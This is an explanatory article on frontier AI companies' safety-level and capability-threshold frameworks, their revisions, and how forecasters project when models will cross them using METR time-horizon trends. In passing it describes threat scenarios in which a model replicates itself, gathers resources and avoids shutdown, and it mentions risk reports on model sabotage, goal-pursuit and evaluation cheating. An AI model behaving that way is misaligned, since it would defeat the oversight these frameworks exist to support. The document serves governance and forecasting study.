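# When AI systems reach high safety levels: thresholds, forecasts and credible reports

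## What the safety levels are and which dates are forecast

AI safety levels are graded categories that companies use to decide how much protection an AI model needs. Each level pairs a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, with safeguards the company plans to have ready once a model has that ability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first scale from a major AI company in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind (2024) the next May. The upper levels describe systems that did not exist when the companies wrote the scales. Forecasters therefore try to estimate when the first such system will arrive and when people outside the company will have good reason to believe it has.

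The scales concern only very large harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defines a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, that would not have happened without it. OpenAI uses almost the same figures. Other policies cover bias, misinformation and privacy.

### Why developers adopted graded levels

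AI developers often don't know even roughly what their next model will do, because a larger or better-trained model can have abilities that nobody planned. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared the situation to new cars that each had some chance of sprouting a rocket boost. Developers therefore need to test often for dangerous abilities and have a written plan, made beforehand, for what to do when a test finds one. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, first suggested policies of this kind.

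Anthropic modelled its plan loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, which require stricter containment as the danger increases. The appeal of this approach is that precautions are proportionate to the risk. A chess program needs no special precautions, while a model that could help to build a weapon needs strong barriers against misuse and against theft of its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Finding that a model has reached a level could therefore cost the company money, which is one reason outsiders want their own evidence.

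Anthropic acknowledged from the start that the analogy with biosafety levels has a weak point: the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, while the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore had to guess at both the danger and the remedy. It defined two levels in detail, promised to define the next one before training a model that needed the level below it, and expected most of its early guesses to change.

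Other companies adopted the general idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

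The lowest level on the 2023 scale, AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1), was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but whose information was too unreliable to be useful in practice or no better than what a search engine finds. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the other leading models of the time belonged there too.

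A model qualified for ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help, which Anthropic measured as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. Anthropic counted anything the model could do after further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. Refusing dangerous requests did not lower a model's level, because someone who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away for less than that amount.

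ASL-4 was only a sketch. Anthropic guessed that it would involve at least one of these:

- In some important field, such as hacking or bioweapons, most of the danger to national security now comes from AI.
- A model can clearly replicate itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world, though a focused human effort could still stop it.
- A model's weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development programme.

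The term "ASL-3" is ambiguous in this scheme, which still causes trouble. A footnote explained that it primarily names a set of safety measures, but that people could also call a model "an ASL-3 model" if its abilities merited those measures. Since October 2024, Anthropic has used the term only for safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps ASL labels for the protections in place today and no longer defines future levels by fixed lists of controls. A forecast of "the first ASL-4 model" therefore has to be restated as a forecast of a particular ability before anyone can check it.

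### OpenAI's High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

OpenAI grades capabilities separately in each area of risk, so one model can be at different levels for biology and hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. It defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

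OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and suitable security while it develops one. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. This affects the date on which a level is identified, because a company that must act during development has to decide earlier whether a model has reached that level.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to do so in one of those ways. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

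The table lists roughly similar thresholds side by side. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 are the names Anthropic used in 2025.

| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known weapons | CBRN-3, tied to ASL-3 safeguards | High (biological and chemical) | CBRN uplift level 1 | Google DeepMind's level also requires extra expected harm "at severe scale" |
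| Helping experts make new weapons | CBRN-4 | Critical (biological and chemical) | No separate level | CBRN-4 concerns state programmes; for Critical, one expert is enough |
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold in 2026 | High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 | One Google DeepMind level stands against two at OpenAI |
| Speeding up or automating AI research | AI R&D threshold | High and Critical (self-improvement) | Acceleration level 1 and automation level 1 | The required speed-ups and baselines differ |

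The companies' thresholds differ most in the last row, though the table doesn't show this. Two companies with identical models could therefore honestly report different levels. Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) can be met if AI progress reaches twice the rate of its fastest extended run before AI contributed much. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's High level requires only the equivalent of giving every researcher a good mid-career engineering assistant.

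Even the weapons rows, where the wording is closest, can mislead. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's post from the second half of 2025, pairs High with CBRN-3 and Critical with CBRN-4, which is a fair approximation. But it also equates reaching CBRN-4 with being "at ASL-4". Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a model that helps skilled teams make new weapons requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, so Anthropic could announce such a model without mentioning ASL-4.

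### Four dates that people confuse

A claim that AI "reached" a level in a certain month can refer to any of four events:

- The model finishes training. This is the training date, and developers often keep it private.
- The developer makes a determination, a formal decision that the model has or has not met the threshold.
- The developer discloses that decision.
- A credible report appears: public evidence from an independent source with the access and competence to know.

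These can overlap or happen in a different order, as they did with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Training and testing were still under way. When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI did not state that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

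So disclosure of a possible Critical model came before training ended, and the firm determination came more than three weeks after the first warning. Someone who had forecast "the first Critical model" could defend 7 August, 1 September or 3 September. The first two dates mark different findings. Saying that a threshold cannot be ruled out means that the tests no longer show the model to be clearly below it, whereas a determination means that the model has been found to meet it. A company may also apply a level's safeguards solely because it cannot rule out the threshold, which is known as precautionary activation.

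Some tests are designed to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure combining computing power with better training methods, grew fourfold. It set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would raise real concern. If the tests measure the right thing, a model that narrowly missed the trigger at one check could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the danger point. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for a similar purpose.

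Other claims come late, sometimes months after a company trained the model. Testers may find better ways to draw out abilities that a released model already had, and Anthropic's first policy included a procedure for that case. For AI research, the definition itself can cause the delay. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress substantially, so nobody can confirm it on the day training ends. The same is true of OpenAI's test, which requires acceleration sustained for several months, although OpenAI also accepts a superhuman research-scientist agent as a faster indicator.

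Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a Risk Report, a public assessment of danger across its models, every three to six months. It also calls for a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any the company has publicly analysed. Google DeepMind's commitment is looser. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform government authorities, but not necessarily the public.

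Independent reports usually come out after the developer's own, because outsiders depend on the developer for access. On 8 May, more than two months after Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) published its review of the report's automated-research section. METR issued two versions, one covering the report it first received and one accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An outside review can thus do more than confirm a public claim.

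But outsiders can also publish evidence before the developer does. By the second half of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 43.8% on a public test of virology laboratory problems, against an average of 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it still said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The virology result was early public evidence of a relevant skill, but it fell well short of a credible report that a model had met the threshold, because answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory work does not show that a model can guide a beginner through it.

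### Medians, markets and resolution criteria

A forecaster's median is the date they think the event is equally likely to come before or after. *AI and Biological Risk* gave late 2026 as its median for AI that helps experts to develop new biological weapons, but stressed how uncertain that date was. A median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread, so two people can both give late 2026 even if only one of them would be astonished if the event took until 2030. A group's median is the middle answer when all its members' answers are put in order.

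In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 37 cents, traders are treating the event as about 37% likely. Other forecasting platforms collect probabilities directly and score them once the outcome is known. Either kind of forecast can reflect the opinions of only a handful of people.

Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding which answer to a forecasting question was right. They should specify the event, the evidence that counts and the deadline, and small differences in wording can matter more than anything about the technology. *AI and Biological Risk* cited only a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce that one of its systems "is ASL-3" before the end of 2025, though Anthropic had already been running Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards for months. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had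 activated the safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model required them, and forecasters doubted that this would count.

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and deployed later models under them, including Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI has designated a model Critical for cybersecurity. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had crossed its AI R&D threshold.

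## How the thresholds were written and rewritten

Anthropic's policy no longer defines ASL-4, so the company could not announce "the first ASL-4 system" today even if it had built one. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy, and six of the eight revisions changed the wording of at least one threshold. The company has never gone 13 months without such a change, so if a forecast looks more than a year ahead, the definition it relies on will probably change before the forecast date.

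The table uses the dates in the changelog that Anthropic attaches to the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main change to the thresholds | Meaning of "ASL-4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First definitions of ASL-2 and ASL-3 | A class of future models, in outline only |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Autonomy trigger becomes a checkpoint; new AI R&D threshold | A set of future safeguards |
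| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New CBRN-4 threshold; AI R&D threshold split in two | Safeguards for CBRN-4 and the higher AI R&D threshold, details to follow |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | None | As in 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; future levels no longer ASLs | None |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New wording for AI R&D | None |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None | None |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons | None |
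| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording for AI R&D | None |

### The promise to define ASL-4

Nobody could write a good definition of ASL-4 in 2023, but a company that waits until it has a model near the next level can write the definition to suit the model. Anthropic (2023) therefore promised in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", with both capability thresholds and early-warning tests.

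Anthropic dropped this promise after about 18 months. If the company had kept it, forecasters would have had a fixed description of ASL-4 and the tests for it before the first ASL-3 model existed.

### October 2024: levels for safeguards, not models

Version 2.0 separated capability thresholds from the safeguards required when a model reached them. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into ASL standards, with deployment standards to prevent misuse by users and security standards to prevent theft of the weights. A model might need the stricter version of only one. Anthropic made the change so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities instead of sorting whole models into broad categories.

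The same revision changed the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, Anthropic chose tests in advance, and a model moved up a level when it passed them. From version 2.0, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In version 2.1, Anthropic stated explicitly that if it could not make that case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. This is why Anthropic could run Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having found that the model needed them.

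Anthropic gave two reasons for abandoning the tests it had fixed in advance. Fixed tests could miss new risks or be more cautious than the real danger warranted, and its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new approach resembled a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of version 2.0, the company said it drew on risk management in other industries where failures have severe consequences.

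Anthropic also dropped the 1% allowance for further work on a model and the sixfold safety buffer in its tests. It concluded that the science of testing was too immature for it to specify exactly how large such a buffer should be. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

Some of these rules had already caused trouble. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that:

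- it had finished one round of tests three days late;
- some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step;
- tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer;
- it had replaced its autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. Anthropic had broken the rules it was now calling too strict. Its judgment may well have been correct, since a rushed test can be worse than one that is three days late, but outsiders had no independent way to check.

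### A worked example: the autonomy trigger

The clearest case of a rewrite changing a model's level involves autonomy. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks that were simpler steps towards copying itself and surviving in the real world. The tasks involved things like gathering resources, navigating computer systems and avoiding shutdown. Each was meant to take a human expert, though not a world-class one, roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic listed five examples and called them placeholders.

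Even the 50% turned out to be ambiguous. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, quotes the rule that Anthropic used for Claude 3. The model had to pass at least half the tasks, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. A model that succeeds on a task only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries:

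1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

So a model with a true success rate of 7% on every task would pass the whole test about half the time. If Anthropic had allowed only one attempt per task, the model would have needed a rate of about 50% to have the same chance. The lenient rule makes sense for an early warning, which is how Anthropic later described the test, but a reader of version 1.0 would expect a very different standard. IAPS also objected that this kind of boundary is hard to translate into risk to society.

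Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks by October 2024, so there is no continuous record of results on the original test to show which model passed first. The nearest substitute is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model needs a horizon of around four hours to complete half of a set of tasks spread between two and eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was probably the first Anthropic model to reach that level, since METR estimated its horizon at nearly five hours. However, METR's range ran from under two hours to about twenty, and its tasks are mostly software work rather than rehearsals for self-replication.

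Opus 4.5 would therefore probably have counted as an ASL-3 model for its autonomy alone under version 1.0, but it would not have under version 2.0. Anthropic had decided that abilities at this level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the trigger into a checkpoint. Version 2.1 specified that when a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update on its progress, and start testing for the full AI R&D thresholds.

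Opus 4.5 ran under ASL-3 safeguards anyway, because Anthropic had applied them since May 2025 out of concern about weapons. Someone who looked only at the label would think the 2023 definition had worked as planned.

### March 2025: a clearer ASL-4, and the end of the promise

Version 2.1 came closest to a usable definition of ASL-4. In it, Anthropic added CBRN-4, a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards. It also split its AI R&D threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and required ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection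 against theft by states.

Forecasters could now ask about specific abilities. But Anthropic left the rest of ASL-4 to "a future update". In the same revision, it dropped its promise to define each level's tests by the time it built models at the level below. It said thresholds do not naturally come in neat groups, so preparing for "the next level" added complexity without much benefit. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

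This became a public dispute in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But the changelog records the decision under March 2025, less than two months before the release. Anthropic later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered warning tests.

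I think both statements are accurate, so the promise was about half kept. CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, written before Opus 4 came out, did describe future dangers, but the detailed tests and most of the safeguards were missing. Anthropic still had a weaker commitment to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. It replaced the whole scheme in February 2026 without having published a full ASL-4 standard.

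### 2026: from fixed lists to arguments

In version 3.0 Anthropic stopped attaching numbered levels to future abilities. It said that fixed lists of controls had proved "overly rigid" and that it would rather specify what a developer should be able to argue. For example, the developer of a model that helps create new biological weapons should make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can choose how to meet that standard.

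The drawback is that people can disagree more easily about whether an argument is good enough than about whether a listed control exists. Anthropic acknowledged this and recommended that outside bodies eventually judge such arguments for all leading developers.

A larger change concerned the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes that promise as part of the first version. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

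Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept some conditional promises. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will also delay if necessary to match them.

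This weakens one reason for forecasters to expect late announcements. When a threshold could force a pause, a company had a strong commercial reason to conclude that its model was still below it. Anthropic has had less reason to do so since February 2026, so a determination made in 2026 is not quite comparable to one made in 2024, even if the threshold's wording is identical.

#### The new biological and chemical threshold

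In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat it was worried about more closely. The threshold now covers models that can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if it lets that team design, test and deploy a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

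The new threshold is stricter than CBRN-4 in some respects and looser in others. A model that greatly sped up an existing state programme could have met CBRN-4, but it would meet the new threshold only if it also replaced the rare specialist. A model that replaced that specialist for a well-funded private group would meet the new threshold even if a state programme, which already employs such people, gained little from it. The new wording also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which CBRN-4 covered.

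Anthropic's comparison now has a fixed baseline. It compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were always the previous generation, each new model might add only a little, and these small gains could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model appearing to cross the threshold.

*AI and Biological Risk* gave its late-2026 median months before this rewrite, so it forecast a somewhat different event from the one Anthropic now tests for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions to both the AI R&D and novel-weapons thresholds since the previous report, so a change in Anthropic's conclusions between the two reports could reflect new models, new wording or both.

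#### December 2026

Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026, but the page still lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the latest. Anthropic has promised to publish any revision on or before the day it takes effect, so the thresholds almost certainly did not change that day.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy on how fast AI development should proceed, to go with its safeguards for individual models. It is unclear whether the policy will include new capability thresholds.

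### OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved their lines

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The April 2025 revision removed the Low and Medium grades, dropped persuasion, and replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement. It also changed some of the criteria for High and Critical. In 2023, a model could reach High for CBRN either by helping an expert develop a new threat or by helping someone with basic training make a weapon. The 2025 definition of High for biology kept only the second criterion. A 2023 forecast of "the first High model" could therefore come true on evidence that would not meet the 2025 definition.

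OpenAI also addressed the collective action problem before Anthropic did. Its April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had one level for helping amateurs with known biological threats and another for helping experts with new ones. In February 2025 the company replaced both with a single CBRN level centred on actors with few resources, so it now has no separate counterpart to CBRN-4. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and a lower tier of tracked levels in April 2026.

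Revising these policies is thus normal across the industry and doesn't always weaken them. But the three companies still don't share definitions, so a forecaster can't solve the problem by switching from one company's scale to another's.

### Do the lines move because models are approaching them?

Critics suspect that developers rewrite a threshold when a model is about to cross it, and the dates of the revisions provide a fair amount of evidence for this.

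Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depended on many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around the safeguards than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

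On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one. On 8 July, Anthropic reworded the new threshold, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models from 15 July, and METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

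Other cases fit the suspicion less well. Anthropic downgraded the 50% autonomy trigger in October 2024. METR's later measurements showed that the best public models at that time had time horizons of under an hour. On a plain reading of version 1.0, those models were far from passing, though on the lenient one-in-ten rule they may have been much closer. Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, even though it had found that the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, because it had promised such reports for its stronger models. In that case the threshold became less clear, but Anthropic still did much of the work that crossing it was supposed to trigger.

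Anthropic has also declared a threshold met when it could have waited. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its November determination about AI R&D partly on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A company that only wanted to delay the announcement would be unlikely to do this.

The timing of the revisions isn't enough to establish motive, because an honest developer would show some of the same pattern. People discover that a definition is vague when they try to apply it to a model that nearly fits. They had little reason to scrutinize the wording of a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of research while such AI seemed decades away.

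The critics have a stronger case about consequences. Rewording a threshold can make it more accurate, but giving up a general promise to pause makes the policy less binding, however good the reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, anticipates anger about the loss of "hard commitments" and answers that the company could always revise the policy, and had specifically reserved the right to do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair point about the text, but it also means that the earlier promises offered less protection than many readers had supposed.

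No one outside Anthropic has to approve a revision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The lack of outside approval matters more than it did in 2023 because, as GovAI points out, such company frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer that rewrites a threshold could, with little work, report whether its next few models would also have met the old wording. Readers could then tell how much of any delay in reaching the threshold came from the technology and how much from the edit.

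## Projecting when a capability will reach a threshold

Even if the wording of a threshold stays fixed, forecasters must estimate when a model will meet it, usually by extending a trend. A forecaster chooses a measure of ability, estimates how fast the best models are improving on it, decides which score counts as crossing the threshold, and finds the date when the trend reaches that score. Choosing the score is the hard part because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their thresholds in words, not as results on a public test.

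### From a trend to a date

If a measure keeps doubling at regular intervals, the formula is:

crossing date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the current value and the threshold. A threshold eight times the current value is three doublings away.

*AI and Biological Risk* used this method in 2025 to estimate when AI would help experts to develop new biological weapons. The author had no good trend in biology to extend, so the post relies on METR's time horizon, which comes mostly from software tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The author guessed that a model would need to handle eight-hour tasks fairly reliably. In minutes, the gap was:

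log₂(480 ÷ 137) ≈ 1.81 doublings

The horizon had been doubling about every four months since early 2024. At that pace, 1.81 doublings take a little over seven months, so the projected date is about March 2026. (The post rounds up to two doublings and gets April.) METR estimated about seven months per doubling for the whole period since 2019, which would put the date at about August 2026.

A model that succeeds half the time isn't very reliable, so the author also estimated when models would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The author assumed that the horizon for 80% success is about a quarter of the horizon for 50%, which means a model would need a 50% horizon of 32 hours. That adds two doublings and moves the dates to November 2026 and October 2027.

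The faster trend was nearly right. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, lists GPT-5.2 at 5.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The 50% horizon therefore passed eight hours about a month earlier than the four-month trend implied and six months earlier than the seven-month trend implied.

The forecast was also partly lucky in its starting point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated older models on a larger set of tasks and raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Starting from 214 minutes, the four-month trend reaches eight hours in late December 2025, so the forecast would have been more than a month too early instead of a month too late. Either error is small for a forecast of this kind.

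The trend has continued since. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 3.5 times from GPT-5's revised figure in the 13 months between the two models' releases, or once every 3.7 months. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

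### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then gives each model six tries at every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve relating success to length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

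P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

P is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t ÷ h)ᵇ must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon only if b is 1.

For GPT-5 that assumption was slightly optimistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon for the model as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of 2 hours 17 minutes. At that ratio, 80% reliability requires about 2.5 extra doublings, which moves the projected date from November 2026 to January 2027.

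Higher reliability would take much longer to reach. If b is 1, the 98% horizon is one forty-ninth of the 50% horizon. That is a difference of 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Some work isn't worth handing to an AI that fails more than 2% of the time. But according to a METR (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons, written by a main author of the original paper, nobody can fit horizons at 99% or above without a much larger and better set of tasks. Even the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, not from a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

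The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Models usually finish much faster, so it is not the length of time a model can work alone. The people METR times are new to the project, like freelancers on their first day. A 50% horizon refers to average success across tasks, not an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

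Estimates of any single model's time horizon are imprecise. METR's error ranges have usually covered a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling, which takes about four months. METR often has no human completion times for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR put at eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the others.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled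 people, a possible bias that remains untested.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for more caution about projections. It refits results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. A forecaster who knew this in early 2025 might reasonably have expected the trend to slow. It didn't, which suggests that the models' underlying ability has been improving faster than before.

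#### Which doubling time to use

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which years are fitted. In METR's January 2026 figures, it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in June 2026.

Different starting points and doubling times can shift the projected date by months for a nearby threshold and by years for a distant one. The original METR paper extended the long-run trend and projected that AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. With a starting point of 40 hours in September 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same formula gives April 2027.

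The trend might also stop being exponential. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But an AI that could do any task a person can would have no limit on its horizon, so growth may have to speed up at some point, and nobody has much data on how. In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only the number that governs this speed-up can move the forecast date of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

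### Where does the threshold lie?

Deciding where the threshold falls on the scale is usually a bigger problem than any of these. In the 2025 example, the author chose eight hours because it seemed reasonable that a model able to do tasks of that length could automate much of an expert's work. The required horizon could easily be four times longer or shorter. A fourfold error moves the projected date by two doubling times, which is eight months on the faster trend and fourteen on the slower one. The table starts from GPT-5's original horizon in August 2025.

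| 50% horizon the threshold requires | Date if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Already reached | Already reached |
| 8 hours | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| 32 hours | November 2026 | October 2027 |
| 128 hours | July 2027 | December 2028 |

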